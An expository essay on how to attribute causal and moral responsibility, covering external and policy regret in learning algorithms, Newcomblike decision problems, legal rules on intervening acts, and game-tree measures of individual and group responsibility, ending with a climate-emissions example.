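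No one can tell from the daily rates whether the factory caused a particular kill. If the waste never prevents a kill, half the kills on discharge days would have happened without it, so each has an even chance of having been caused by the factory. But the waste might also prevent some kills, perhaps by poisoning a parasite. In the extreme case, it prevents every kill that would otherwise have happened on discharge days and causes all the kills that do happen on those days, and the rates are still 1 and 2 per cent.

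Even if the waste never saves fish, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 discharges made any difference. Before the period starts, the factory is responsible for one expected kill. Afterwards, the actual number of kills it caused may be zero, one or several, and we cannot tell which from the record of dead fish.

Repetition allows an investigator to estimate the average effect of a discharge. She can toss a coin each morning to decide whether the factory discharges, so that discharges no longer tend to fall on hot days. When kills are rare, she needs many days of data. After 100 days with a discharge and 100 without, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the effect itself. Reducing it to half a point takes nearly 1,200 days of each kind, or more than six years in all. By then she has a fairly good estimate of the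 average effect, but she still cannot tell what effect Tuesday's discharge had.

A daily coin toss can also miss an effect entirely. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) imagine a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and the careful days are safer. But once many cars on the road always drive carefully and people know it, drivers start cutting in front of them. Journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The manufacturer needed to know the effect of always driving carefully, and the experiment, though correct, measured only the effect of a single careful day.

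### External regret and policy regret

The theory of learning algorithms has a measure for each of these questions. Let u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>) be the agent's payoff in round t, which may depend on its earlier acts as well as its present one. Both measures compare the agent's total over T rounds with what it would have earned by repeating the best single action a. In the notation of *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, and leaving out averages over chance, they are

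External regret = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub>, a) − Σ<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>)

Policy regret = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub>(a, …, a) − Σ<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>).

Standard regret, also called external regret, compares the agent's acts with alternatives while holding fixed the responses that its actual acts provoked. In the river example, the payoff depends only on the present act, so standard regret equals the regret calculated with the responses that the alternatives would have provoked.

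*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* points out that when the environment does respond to an algorithm's actions, the algorithm can reduce its external regret without performing any better. If it keeps taking an action that always provokes the worst possible response, every alternative looks equally bad, so it incurs no external regret.

### A hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

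In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move.

A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The opponent cooperates once and defects 99 times, and against those fixed moves no single action does better than defecting, so external regret is 0. But if the player had always cooperated, the opponent would have too. The player would have earned 300, so policy regret is 196.

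A player who always cooperates earns 300. If the opponent's 100 recorded cooperations are held fixed, always defecting would have earned 500, so external regret is 200. But the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first round, so defecting would not have earned more than 300, and policy regret is 0.

| Conduct over 100 rounds | Earned | Best fixed action against the recorded moves | External regret | Best fixed action if the opponent responds | Policy regret |
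|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 | 300 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* uses the same game to show why standard learning algorithms fail to discover cooperation. These algorithms compare losses one step at a time, and in any single step defecting is better. The paper's remedy is to follow one course of action for longer and longer periods before judging it.

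An act-level comparison changes one move of a player who always defects to cooperation and lets the opponent respond, while the player's other moves stay the same. A change in the first round gains 2 points, because the player gives up 2 at once and earns 5 instead of 1 in the next round. A change in any round from the second to the ninety-ninth gains 3, and a change in the last round loses 1. These effects add up to 295, far more than the 196 points the player loses by always defecting instead of always cooperating. The calculation for each of the first ninety-nine rounds includes the gain from exploiting an opponent who has just been persuaded to cooperate, which a player who always cooperated would never receive.

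As a measure of how much the player lost by defecting, 196 is right and 0 is plainly wrong. But policy regret depends on which alternatives are considered. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) points out that the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This earns 302, so a player who always cooperates has a policy regret of 0 compared with fixed actions and 2 compared with all possible sequences.

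*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the list in a different way. Its measure, repeated policy regret, compares the player with strategies that can respond to the history of play and change over time. When two players both use tit-for-tat, their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because each could have exploited the other's recorded cooperation, but their repeated policy regret per round shrinks towards zero. If both players instead minimise external regret, their average play converges on mutual defection, which gives each of them a third of the payoff they would get with tit-for-tat.

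Repeated policy regret is more general, but without restrictions on how players use their memories, it also grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. Liu and colleagues therefore require players to behave similarly after similar histories.

*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses more closely on single actions, in games where players move between states. At each visit to a state, its measure replaces the player's present action and evaluates what follows using the strategies that all the players had at that time. This is suitable for checking whether anyone could gain from a single departure from equilibrium, but it leaves out any later change of strategy that the departure might provoke.

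### When the response can be learned

Policy regret depends on how the environment would have responded to actions the algorithm did not take. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* proves that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every possible environment. The proof uses an environment in which losses depend only on the first action. With two actions available, the algorithm must choose at least one of them in the first round with a probability p of 1/2 or more. If the algorithm starts with that action, the environment imposes the maximum loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, it imposes no loss. Over T rounds, the algorithm's expected loss is about pT, though it would have lost nothing by always taking the other action. Its external regret is zero because its actions after the first round do not affect its losses.

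This result limits only what an agent can learn about the effects it causes. The policy-level comparison is still well defined, and it attributes the entire loss to the first act. An agent that could not have known this would lack the belief that moral responsibility requires.

An ordinary algorithm can keep policy regret low by working in batches if the environment's memory is bounded, meaning that its response depends only on the agent's last m actions. In each batch, the algorithm chooses an action, repeats it for a fixed number of rounds greater than m, and learns only from the average result. The previous action affects only the first m rounds of each batch.

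Tit-for-tat has a memory of one round, so batches of 100 rounds work well. A batch of cooperation earns an average of 2.97 points per round if it follows a batch of defection, and 3 if it follows cooperation. A batch of defection earns 1.04 after cooperation and 1 after defection. By comparing batches, the algorithm can learn that cooperating earns more, which it could never learn by comparing single rounds.

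If an algorithm's external regret grows as T<sup>1/2</sup>, batching gives policy regret that grows as T<sup>2/3</sup>. Ignoring constants, with a million rounds the batches should be about 100 rounds long and the total policy regret is on the order of 10,000. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* cites later work showing that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general when it observes only the results of the actions it takes.

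An investigator studying the river can use the same method. Suppose the angling club restocks the river according to the past week's discharges. She should have the factory discharge for several months and then stop for several months, rather than toss a coin every day. She should ignore the first week after each change and use the rest of the record to measure the club's settled response to each policy.

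The environment that *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* uses to prove that the two regrets can conflict has three payoffs:

- 1/2 if the agent repeats the action it took in the last two rounds;
- 1 if its last two actions were the same and it now does something different;
- 0 if its last two actions differed, whatever it does now.

Ignoring the start, an agent that always takes the same action earns 50 over 100 rounds, the most it can earn. But its external regret is 50, because the other action would have earned 1 in every round given the history the agent actually produced. An agent that alternates between two actions earns nothing. Its external regret is 0, because no action could have earned anything after such a history, but its policy regret is 50. In this environment, an agent can have low external regret only by acting in ways that reduce what it can earn later.

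According to the paper, such environments are unlikely when the opponent is pursuing its own interests. If both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves would, on average, hardly alter what it does next. Common algorithms are stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because it responds fully to a single move. Liu and colleagues object that the assumption makes opponents insensitive to recent events. Since the two kinds of regret agree when the opponent barely responds, the result is little help in assigning responsibility for a response that actually happened.

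Liu and colleagues observe that a deviation in an early round can affect play long afterwards even if every player has a short memory. For example, an opponent might remember only the last round and defect whenever either side defected in it. A single defection by the player then makes the opponent defect forever, because it keeps responding to its own last move.

In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) extend policy regret to episodes in which the situation changes from step to step. Each episode starts from the same situation, and the opponent responds to the learner's recent policies. In one of their examples, a government sets taxes and citizens respond, perhaps by moving to a state with lower rates. They find that bounding the opponent's memory is no longer enough, because if the opponent's way of responding may change arbitrarily between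 episodes, the number of episodes the learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Even if the opponent follows a fixed rule, the learner may have to try every policy separately. With ten situations, ten steps and two actions, there are 2<sup>100</sup> deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. Policy regret can then grow as slowly as T<sup>1/2</sup>.

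*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* obtains the same rate when the learner sees only part of the situation. Its algorithm keeps to one policy for long stretches, but ends a stretch early if the results contradict the model it used to choose the policy. The opponent's memory adds only a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The paper also proves that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly, even against a fixed opponent with no memory. The regret therefore comes mainly from having to learn about the environment.

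An investigator's record can support a policy-level claim when three conditions hold. The effects of earlier conduct on the environment must fade, the rule by which the environment responds must stay the same, and the environment must respond to untried conduct much as it did to similar conduct in the record. Otherwise the claim may still be true, but it rests more on the investigator's model than on the record.

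An agent may not know whether the environment is responding to it. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, considers an advertiser who bids repeatedly on a platform that sets a minimum price. Suppose the advertisement is worth 4 to the advertiser, while the platform knows only that it is worth 2 or 4. The platform charges 3 for the first 100 rounds. The advertiser gains from paying 3, so it soon bids high. Its bids reveal that the advertisement is worth 4, and the platform charges 3.90 for the next 900 rounds.

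An advertiser that always bids high earns 100 in the first phase and 90 in the second, 190 in total. Always bidding low earns nothing, so both external regret and policy regret against fixed actions are 0. But if the advertiser had bid low for the first 100 rounds, the platform would have charged 1.90 afterwards, and bidding high from then on would have earned 1,890. Regret against fixed actions therefore doesn't measure the 1,700 the advertiser lost by bidding high early.

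Okumura's solution is to test whether the environment is stationary. His algorithm first establishes a baseline by exploring in a way that does not depend on the advertiser's value. It then learns in the usual way while comparing its results with the baseline, and permanently stops trading if the comparison suggests that the platform is adapting.

### When the environment responds to the policy itself

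Tit-for-tat responds to the player's past actions, but other environments respond to what the agent is disposed to do before it acts. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor places two boxes in front of an agent. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. Given what is already in the boxes, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, but agents who take only the opaque box usually find $1,000,000 in it.

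Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, in which payoffs depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. In their version of the problem, the agent takes one box with probability p. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p. For any given policy, therefore, the act of taking both boxes is better by 5. The average payoff of the policy as a whole is

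p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which rises from 5 for an agent that always takes both boxes to 10 for one that always takes one. The act-level and policy-level comparisons favour opposite conduct in a single round, without any history.

The self-driving car and the video service are less artificial cases. Users of the video service avoid a cat video because they know that watching it will fill their recommendations with cats. Models that change the data they later learn from raise a similar problem.

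Ordinary learning does not find the best policy in these environments. Bell and colleagues study algorithms that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an algorithm settles on a policy while continuing to explore, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best one given the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the algorithm gets 5 when it could have got 10.

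In another of their examples, Death predicts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and goes there. The traveller earns 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him. Always choosing the same city earns 0, but tossing a coin earns 5 on average. For a traveller who tosses a coin, neither city is a better choice. The benefit comes entirely from the traveller's unpredictable policy, so comparing individual acts cannot reveal it.

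In the discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy argues that a learning agent that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will come to take one box, because it will learn that the money appears when it does so. Kosoy explains that this happens if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. If the predictor only reads the agent's program and ignores its choices, the agent will take both boxes. The apparent contradiction with Bell and colleagues comes from this difference between predictors.

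A predictor that expects the agent to repeat its last choice is playing tit-for-tat. The agent's acts cause the later predictions, so ordinary policy regret covers the case. Abram Demski objects that an agent that cares little about the future, or expects no further rounds, will still take both boxes. Kosoy accepts this but replies that such an agent is getting what it wants, since it prefers the immediate reward. Demski is not satisfied, because a predictor able to read the agent's program would have rewarded a one-boxing agent in the first round. They disagree about whether to evaluate the choice or the disposition behind it.

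### Causing an outcome and being evidence for it

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, approach the problem through the agent's beliefs. A hidden state s, such as the contents of the opaque box, influences both the act a and the outcome e. Evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence about the hidden state, while causal decision theory sets the act by intervention and leaves beliefs about the state alone:

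Evidential: P(e | a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

Causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(e | s, a) P(s).

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box and causal decision theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory does worse in a case where a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so evidential decision theory recommends against it.

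When an agent makes several decisions, the evidential theory has two versions. The agent can treat either its next act alone or its entire future policy as evidence. Suppose it can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that uses its whole policy as evidence notes that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, concludes that it is probably healthy and skips the doctor. An agent that uses only its next act as evidence goes to the doctor.

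The causal theory does not divide in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that, given the history so far, intervening to set the whole future policy leads to the same prediction of the next outcome as intervening to set only the next act. This holds because later acts set by intervention provide no evidence about earlier events. The theorem concerns one outcome at a time, so it does not remove the difference between act-level and policy-level comparisons of total effects. For example, against tit-for-tat, the player's plans for round 50 do not affect round 1, but always cooperating earns 196 points more than always defecting.

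Responsibility for an effect should follow the causal version. Someone who pets a kitten has not given herself a parasite, even if her behaviour strongly suggests that she has one. In Newcomb's problem, responsibility for the contents of the box therefore depends on whether the policy causes the prediction. In Everitt and colleagues' model it does not, because the hidden state influences the agent's acts and not the reverse. In the model Bell and colleagues use, the policy is an input to the environment, so changing the policy changes the contents of the box.

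The right model depends on when the policy was fixed. In a variation by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 before facing the boxes for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both. A causal agent signs if the prediction has not yet happened, because the contract can still affect it. The agent then takes one box and ends up with $700,000, compared with $1,000 without the contract. If the prediction has already happened, it does not sign. Likewise, a manufacturer that installs a careful driving policy in thousands of cars causes other drivers to expect careful driving, but a single careful journey by one of the cars does not, because the drivers it meets have already formed their expectations.

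### Responses that other people choose freely

If the tit-for-tat player is a person, the policy-level comparison makes someone who always defects responsible for the effects of 99 defections that another person chose. The best-known reason for objecting to this comes from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. On their account, quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second intends to exploit the situation. Lawyers call the second person's act a new intervening act.

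The House of Lords applied this principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man died after injecting himself with a drug that the defendant had supplied. The court held that the defendant had not caused the injection, because the victim's decision to inject was voluntary and informed. The principle also agrees with ordinary judgement. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's view that people treat free choices as special when they select causes.

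The first reply is that the rule limits legal responsibility and does not describe causal dependence. Glanville Williams, a strong defender of the rule, conceded that it is not a scientific theory and that one can study human behaviour as the product of causal influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* similarly separates the conditions that make something a cause from the grounds for limiting responsibility. A player can therefore be causally responsible for provoking defections without being to blame for them.

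The courts also make many exceptions. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes cases in which they attribute a person's reaction to whoever created the situation:

- In *Blaue*, the victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and the court still held that the attacker had caused her death.
- When a police officer shot a hostage whom a suspect was using as a shield, the suspect remained responsible for the death, although the officer's conduct was voluntary and negligent enough to create civil liability.
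- In *Wallace*, a man whose former lover had disfigured him with acid chose euthanasia after months of suffering. The Court of Appeal allowed a murder charge to go to the jury, asking whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

The article suggests that these cases may differ from *Kennedy*. The defendant in *Kennedy* put no pressure on the victim, who could have left the drug alone, while the other defendants put someone in a position where they had to react. Tit-for-tat is closer to these other cases than to *Kennedy*, since the opponent has to move in the next round and responds to the player by a fixed, predictable rule. Holding the player responsible need not excuse the opponent, just as the suspect's responsibility did not excuse the police officer.

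The objection is more persuasive when others respond by repairing much of the harm. Suppose the factory's discharges kill 100 fish a week and the angling club therefore adds 80. If the factory stopped, the club would stop too, and the river would gain only 20 fish a week. Under the policy-level comparison, the factory thus appears to get credit for the anglers' work. The figure of 20 is correct for the effect on the number of fish in the river, but a full account also has to include the 100 fish the factory killed and the 80 it caused the club to buy.

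The objection also holds when someone exploits the situation for his own purposes. If a poacher dynamites the river because he knows that everyone will blame the factory for the dead fish, a policy of never discharging might have prevented those deaths too, so a forecast of that policy's effects should include them. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, however, the poacher's free choice would normally relieve the factory of responsibility for them.

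## Theory for a few decisions taken in order

So far, North and South have each chosen without seeing what the other chose. Suppose instead that North decides on Monday and South on Tuesday, after looking at the water. North's act is now part of the situation South faces, and South's act may be a response to it. If there are only a few such steps, a modeller can list every possible sequence of decisions.

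### Game trees

Game theorists model a few decisions taken in order with a game tree, also known as an extensive-form game. The tree starts at a single node, where one agent moves. Each action open to that agent is a branch leading to another node, where another agent moves or a random event with known probabilities determines the next branch. Every path ends in an outcome, and the modeller marks which outcomes are harmful.

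The tree also represents what each agent knows when it moves. If South cannot tell whether North has discharged, the modeller joins South's two nodes into one information set, and South must choose the same action at both. Simultaneous choice is the case in which the second agent does not know what the first did. An agent's strategy gives its action at each of its information sets, so it is a policy for the whole tree.

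The strategic test for one-shot decisions also applies here, with a small change. An agent is responsible for a harm if, at some point on the path that led to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

### What the order of decisions changes

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* illustrates the effect of order with three dancers at a salsa competition. Ann, Bob and Charles each pick a red, white or blue costume, and the officials will disqualify the team unless Ann's colour matches Bob's or Charles's. Ann wears red, Bob white and Charles blue.

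If they chose simultaneously, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chose first, Bob and Charles could each have copied her, so both are responsible. If Ann chose after one man and before the other, she and the man who chose last are responsible. If she chose last, she alone is responsible, because she could have matched either man and neither of them could have guaranteed a match.

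The last order removes the gap without creating diffusion, but only by giving Ann full control of the result. With three colours to choose from, she can always match one of the men or avoid matching either. The paper cites a finding by Naumov and Tao that extends this trade-off to one broad class of procedures. If everyone can see earlier moves, those procedures avoid gaps only if, on every path, some agent at some point can force either result.

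Taking decisions in order does not always ensure that someone is responsible for the outcome. In many American states, a governor can grant clemency only if a board supports it. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, uses the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder, and who petitioned for clemency in 2014. If the board, which moves first, rejects such a petition, the prisoner stays in prison and nobody is responsible under the strategic test. The board could not have guaranteed his release, because the governor might have refused it, and the governor never got to decide. If the governor moved first and refused, nobody would be responsible either, for the same reasons with the roles swapped.

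The clemency procedure has the same structure as the one-dose lake, where either factory can kill the fish but neither can save them alone. If North discharges on Monday, South cannot save the fish on Tuesday. North could not have guaranteed that they would live either, because South could have discharged even if North had not.

Choosing in turn cannot remove diffusion either. If two agents each have a sure way to prevent the harm when they choose simultaneously, each still has one when they choose in turn. Both factories on the two-dose lake therefore remain responsible, whichever goes first.

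A one-shot table of choices and results cannot represent these differences. Shi and Naumov (2025) point out in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* that the two orders of the clemency procedure produce the same table. Yet if the board favours clemency and the governor opposes it, the governor is responsible for the prisoner staying in prison when the governor moves second, and nobody is responsible when the governor moves first.

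Someone designing a committee or a network of machines might want to check in advance for gaps and diffusion of responsibility. The check is quick if the whole decision tree is given, but 20 agents with two options each already produce more than a million paths. Designers are more likely to describe the procedure with a compact logical formula, and then the check is very hard, even if each agent acts only once, in a fixed order.

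Ruling out gaps requires showing that, for every harmful course of events, some agent had an action that would have prevented the harm under every continuation. Ruling out diffusion requires showing that, for every course of events and every pair of alternatives that two agents might have taken, there is some continuation under which at least one of them would have failed to prevent the harm. The first condition has three alternating layers of "every" and "some" and the second has only two, so ruling out diffusion belongs to a lower class of difficulty (Π<sub>2</sub>-complete rather than Π<sub>3</sub>-complete). Surprisingly, checking for both at once is no harder than checking for diffusion alone.

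### Seeing to it that something happens

When the board rejects a petition, its decision settles the matter, so it is odd to find nobody responsible. Shi therefore adds a second form of responsibility, for an agent who sees to it that something happens.

Shi rejects two simpler definitions. Under the first, an agent is responsible for an outcome if his strategy guaranteed it. But if the board rejects the petition, nobody can observe what the governor would have done, and it seems wrong to hold him responsible for a plan he never carried out. Under the second, the responsible agent is the one who removed the last chance of a different outcome. A doctor who leaves a patient in mortal danger for six days and cures him on the seventh would then be responsible for the patient's survival, although the patient might have died on any of those six days.

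Under Shi's own definition, an agent sees to it that an outcome occurs if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of a different outcome. The doctor lost the ability to guarantee a cure when she waited, so she did not see to it that the patient recovered. The board that rejects a petition sees to it that the prisoner stays in prison, and so does the governor if the board supports the petition and he refuses it. On the one-dose lake, North discharges on Monday and so sees to it that the fish die.

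Even together, the two forms leave gaps. Suppose three directors vote aloud, one after another, on whether their factory will discharge its waste, and the first two vote yes. No director could have guaranteed that the motion would fail, because the other two could have passed it. The second director removed the last chance that it would fail, but she could not have guaranteed from the start that it would pass. So neither form of responsibility applies to anyone.

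Shi's solution is higher-order responsibility, which means responsibility for the fact that someone, or no one, is responsible. If either of the first two directors had voted no, the motion could have passed only with the last director's vote, and he would have been responsible because he could have stopped it. The first two directors could each have prevented the gap, so both are responsible for it. Shi proves that if the outcome was avoidable, going up enough orders always identifies someone responsible.

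Shi and Naumov consider higher orders of responsibility especially useful when the responsible agent is a child or a machine, because holding such an agent to account would make no sense. One can then look for whoever is responsible for that agent's responsibility. But this higher-order responsibility may have little to do with blame. If the board supports a prisoner's petition and the governor refuses it, the board has done all it could for the prisoner. It is still responsible for the governor's responsibility, because he would have had nothing to decide if the board had rejected the petition.

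The result also depends on everyone knowing all the earlier moves. When some moves are hidden, Shi and Naumov find that gaps may persist at every order and that no satisfactory definition of "seeing to it" can rely on the structure of the tree. Their trees contain no probabilities, and they acknowledge that such trees don't suit long interactions without a natural starting point.

### Responsible groups and the Shapley value

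*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) first defines three ways a group can be responsible for an outcome, then divides the responsibility among the group's members. Under each definition, a group is responsible only if no smaller part of it meets the same condition.

- A group has forward responsibility if, from the start of the tree, it has a joint strategy that avoids the outcome whatever the others and chance do.
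- It has strategic backward responsibility if the outcome occurred and, at some point on the actual path, the group could have guaranteed avoiding it, given what its members knew between them.
- It has causal backward responsibility if it could have avoided the outcome by following a different strategy while the others kept to their strategies and chance turned out as it did.

To divide responsibility, they use the Shapley value, a standard method for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine that the agents join a group one at a time in random order. At some point the group comes to include a responsible group, and the agent who has just joined gets the credit. An agent's share is the proportion of all possible orders in which this happens:

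share of i = (1/n!) × Σ [g(those already in, with i) − g(those already in)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders, and g is 1 for a set of agents that contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise.

If both factories discharge without seeing each other, each factory's share is 1/2 in both lakes under all three definitions. In the one-dose lake, only the two factories together could have saved the fish, so whichever joins second completes the responsible group. In the two-dose lake, either factory could have saved them alone, so the first to join is enough to form a responsible group. These shares determine how to divide the bill, which the group definition in the one-shot theory left open, but unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, they don't distinguish between the lakes.

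The causal version holds the other agents' strategies fixed rather than their moves, which matters when agents respond to each other. Suppose North discharges into the one-dose lake on Monday and South follows on Tuesday. If South would have discharged anyway, each factory's share is 1/2. If South discharged only because North had, North's share is 1, because it could have saved the fish by holding back. South's share in that case is 0, because the fish were already doomed by Tuesday.

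In an example from Baier and colleagues, four bystanders arrive one after another at a car accident with three victims, and each can save one victim. Only the first helps. If the other three would have stood by whatever happened, each has a share of 1/3 in the deaths. But if the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third could have saved both remaining victims by helping. Her share then rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth bystanders have 1/6 each.

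The bystanders behave identically in both versions, which differ only in what the fourth would have done. That difference should count if the third bystander's effect includes her influence on others. It also makes her share depend on a fact about someone else that may be impossible to establish. Shi's objection to relying on unobserved strategies applies here too.

Strategic backward responsibility avoids this problem by considering only what agents could have guaranteed. If the first and third bystanders help and the other two do not, the fourth is fully responsible for the remaining death. She knew that preventing it was up to her, whereas the second could still hope that others would help. The other definition can give a different answer about the same accident because it depends on what would have happened.

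### Measuring risk without predicting other people

Under some of the one-shot measures, a factory could excuse its discharge by expecting the other factories to discharge too. Heitzig and Hiller (2020) rule out this excuse in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* by not assigning probabilities to other agents' choices.

The theory distinguishes between probability and ambiguity. A decision tree has a chance node where the probabilities are known, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain, and an ambiguity node where one can list the possibilities but has no good grounds for assigning probabilities, as when several climate models disagree. Other people's free choices count as ambiguous too. Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, defend this with the case of a firing squad. They argue that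 each soldier may be nearly certain that someone else will shoot, but that this should not reduce his responsibility for shooting.

A scenario resolves everything ambiguous, including what other agents do and which node of its information set the agent is actually at. Let ℓ(v, σ, ζ) be the probability of the harm from node v onwards if the agent follows strategy σ in scenario ζ. Hiller and Heitzig compare four measures of backward-looking responsibility, each of which gives every act the agent took a score and adds up the scores.

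The first measure is the amount by which an act raises the guaranteed probability of harm, which is the probability in the best case:

γ(v) = min<sub>σ</sub> min<sub>ζ</sub> ℓ(v, σ, ζ).

The second is the amount by which an act raises the lowest worst-case probability that the agent can achieve:

μ(v) = min<sub>σ</sub> max<sub>ζ</sub> ℓ(v, σ, ζ).

The third considers each scenario separately. It calculates the lowest probability of harm the agent could still achieve in that scenario, and how much the act *a* raises it. The risk taken is the largest increase in any scenario:

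ω(v, ζ) = min<sub>σ</sub> ℓ(v, σ, ζ)

ϱ(v, a) = max<sub>ζ</sub> [ω(v<sub>a</sub>, ζ) − ω(v, ζ)],

where v<sub>a</sub> is the node to which the act leads. The fourth counts only negligence, meaning the risk taken in excess of the smallest risk available:

ϱ(v, a) − min<sub>a′</sub> ϱ(v, a′).

They test these measures on small cases. In one, "load and shoot", one agent may load a gun, and a second, who does not know whether it is loaded, may fire it at an innocent person. As in the two-dose lake, the harm requires both acts. In another, "rock throwing", one agent may break a window with a rock, and a second may throw another without knowing whether the first has thrown. As in the one-dose lake, either act is enough. Hiller and Heitzig argue that the second agent should get the full score for firing or throwing, whatever the first agent did, because, as far as it knew, its act might decide whether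 the harm occurred.

In a third case, the agent has no safe option. Humanity doesn't know whether an ice age is coming and has to decide whether to warm the Earth. Warming would prevent a disaster if the ice age is coming and cause one if it isn't.

| Measure | Fires an unloaded gun | Throws after the window is broken | Ice age case, right guess | Ice age case, wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
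| 1. Guaranteed probability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Worst-case probability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Risk taken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Negligence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second measure fails badly in the rock-throwing case. The second agent has to allow for the possibility that the window is already broken, so its throw cannot make the worst case any worse. The measure therefore gives this agent 0 even if its rock was the only one thrown.

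The third and fourth measures both give the results Hiller and Heitzig want for the gun and the rock, but differ on the ice age. Humanity is responsible whatever it does under the third measure, and never responsible under the fourth, even when its choice brings on the disaster. Hiller and Heitzig see no reasonable way to avoid both results, and leave the choice between them to the modeller.

Heitzig and Hiller also consider a case in which humanity could have found out which danger it faced before deciding. Under the second and third measures, an agent that declines to learn and then guesses is responsible even if it guesses right. The fourth measure lacks this advantage, because an agent can escape all responsibility by choosing to remain ignorant. Declining to learn carries no risk in this measure's sense, since in each scenario the agent could still go on to make the right choice, and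 once the agent is ignorant, both guesses are equally risky.

Treating other people's choices as ambiguous also has drawbacks. In a vote between two options, anyone who votes for the harmful one gets the full score, however wide the margin and whatever the polls predicted. Chockler and Halpern would give each voter 1/6 in an 11–0 result. When there are three or more options and the one with the most votes wins, the third measure assigns full responsibility to every small minority, however it votes, because some other vote might have combined better with other people's votes. The fourth assigns none to anyone in such a minority, including those who voted for the harmful option. Because each measure gives all these voters the same score, neither helps to decide which of them were responsible.

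A more basic difficulty is that an agent who fires an unloaded gun gets the full score for a death that never happened. Hiller and Heitzig accept this because they do not want responsibility to depend on luck, and they describe their aim as normative. Their score is a reasonable measure of how recklessly someone acted, but not of causal responsibility, which depends on whether anyone died.

### A climate decision with three agents

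Hiller and Heitzig apply their third and fourth measures to a simplified decision about emissions from 2018 to 2040. The European Union and the United States, treated as one agent, first choose high or low emissions. China chooses next without knowing their choice, and the rest of the world chooses last, knowing both choices. High emissions means continuing at 2017 levels, while low emissions means keeping within a per-capita share of the carbon budget that, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, gives a 66 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

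The harm is warming of 1.5°C or more. Its probability is between 0 and 34 per cent if total emissions stay below 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, between 35 and 50 per cent if they are between 420 and 580 billion, and between 51 and 100 per cent if they exceed 580 billion. The exact probability within each range is ambiguous.

| Agent | Low emissions (billion tonnes) | High emissions (billion tonnes) | Difference | Score for choosing high |
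|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and United States | 46.4 | 207 | 160.6 | 50% |
| China | 83.5 | 253 | 169.5 | 66% |
| Rest of the world | 289.9 | 391 | 101.1 | not calculated |

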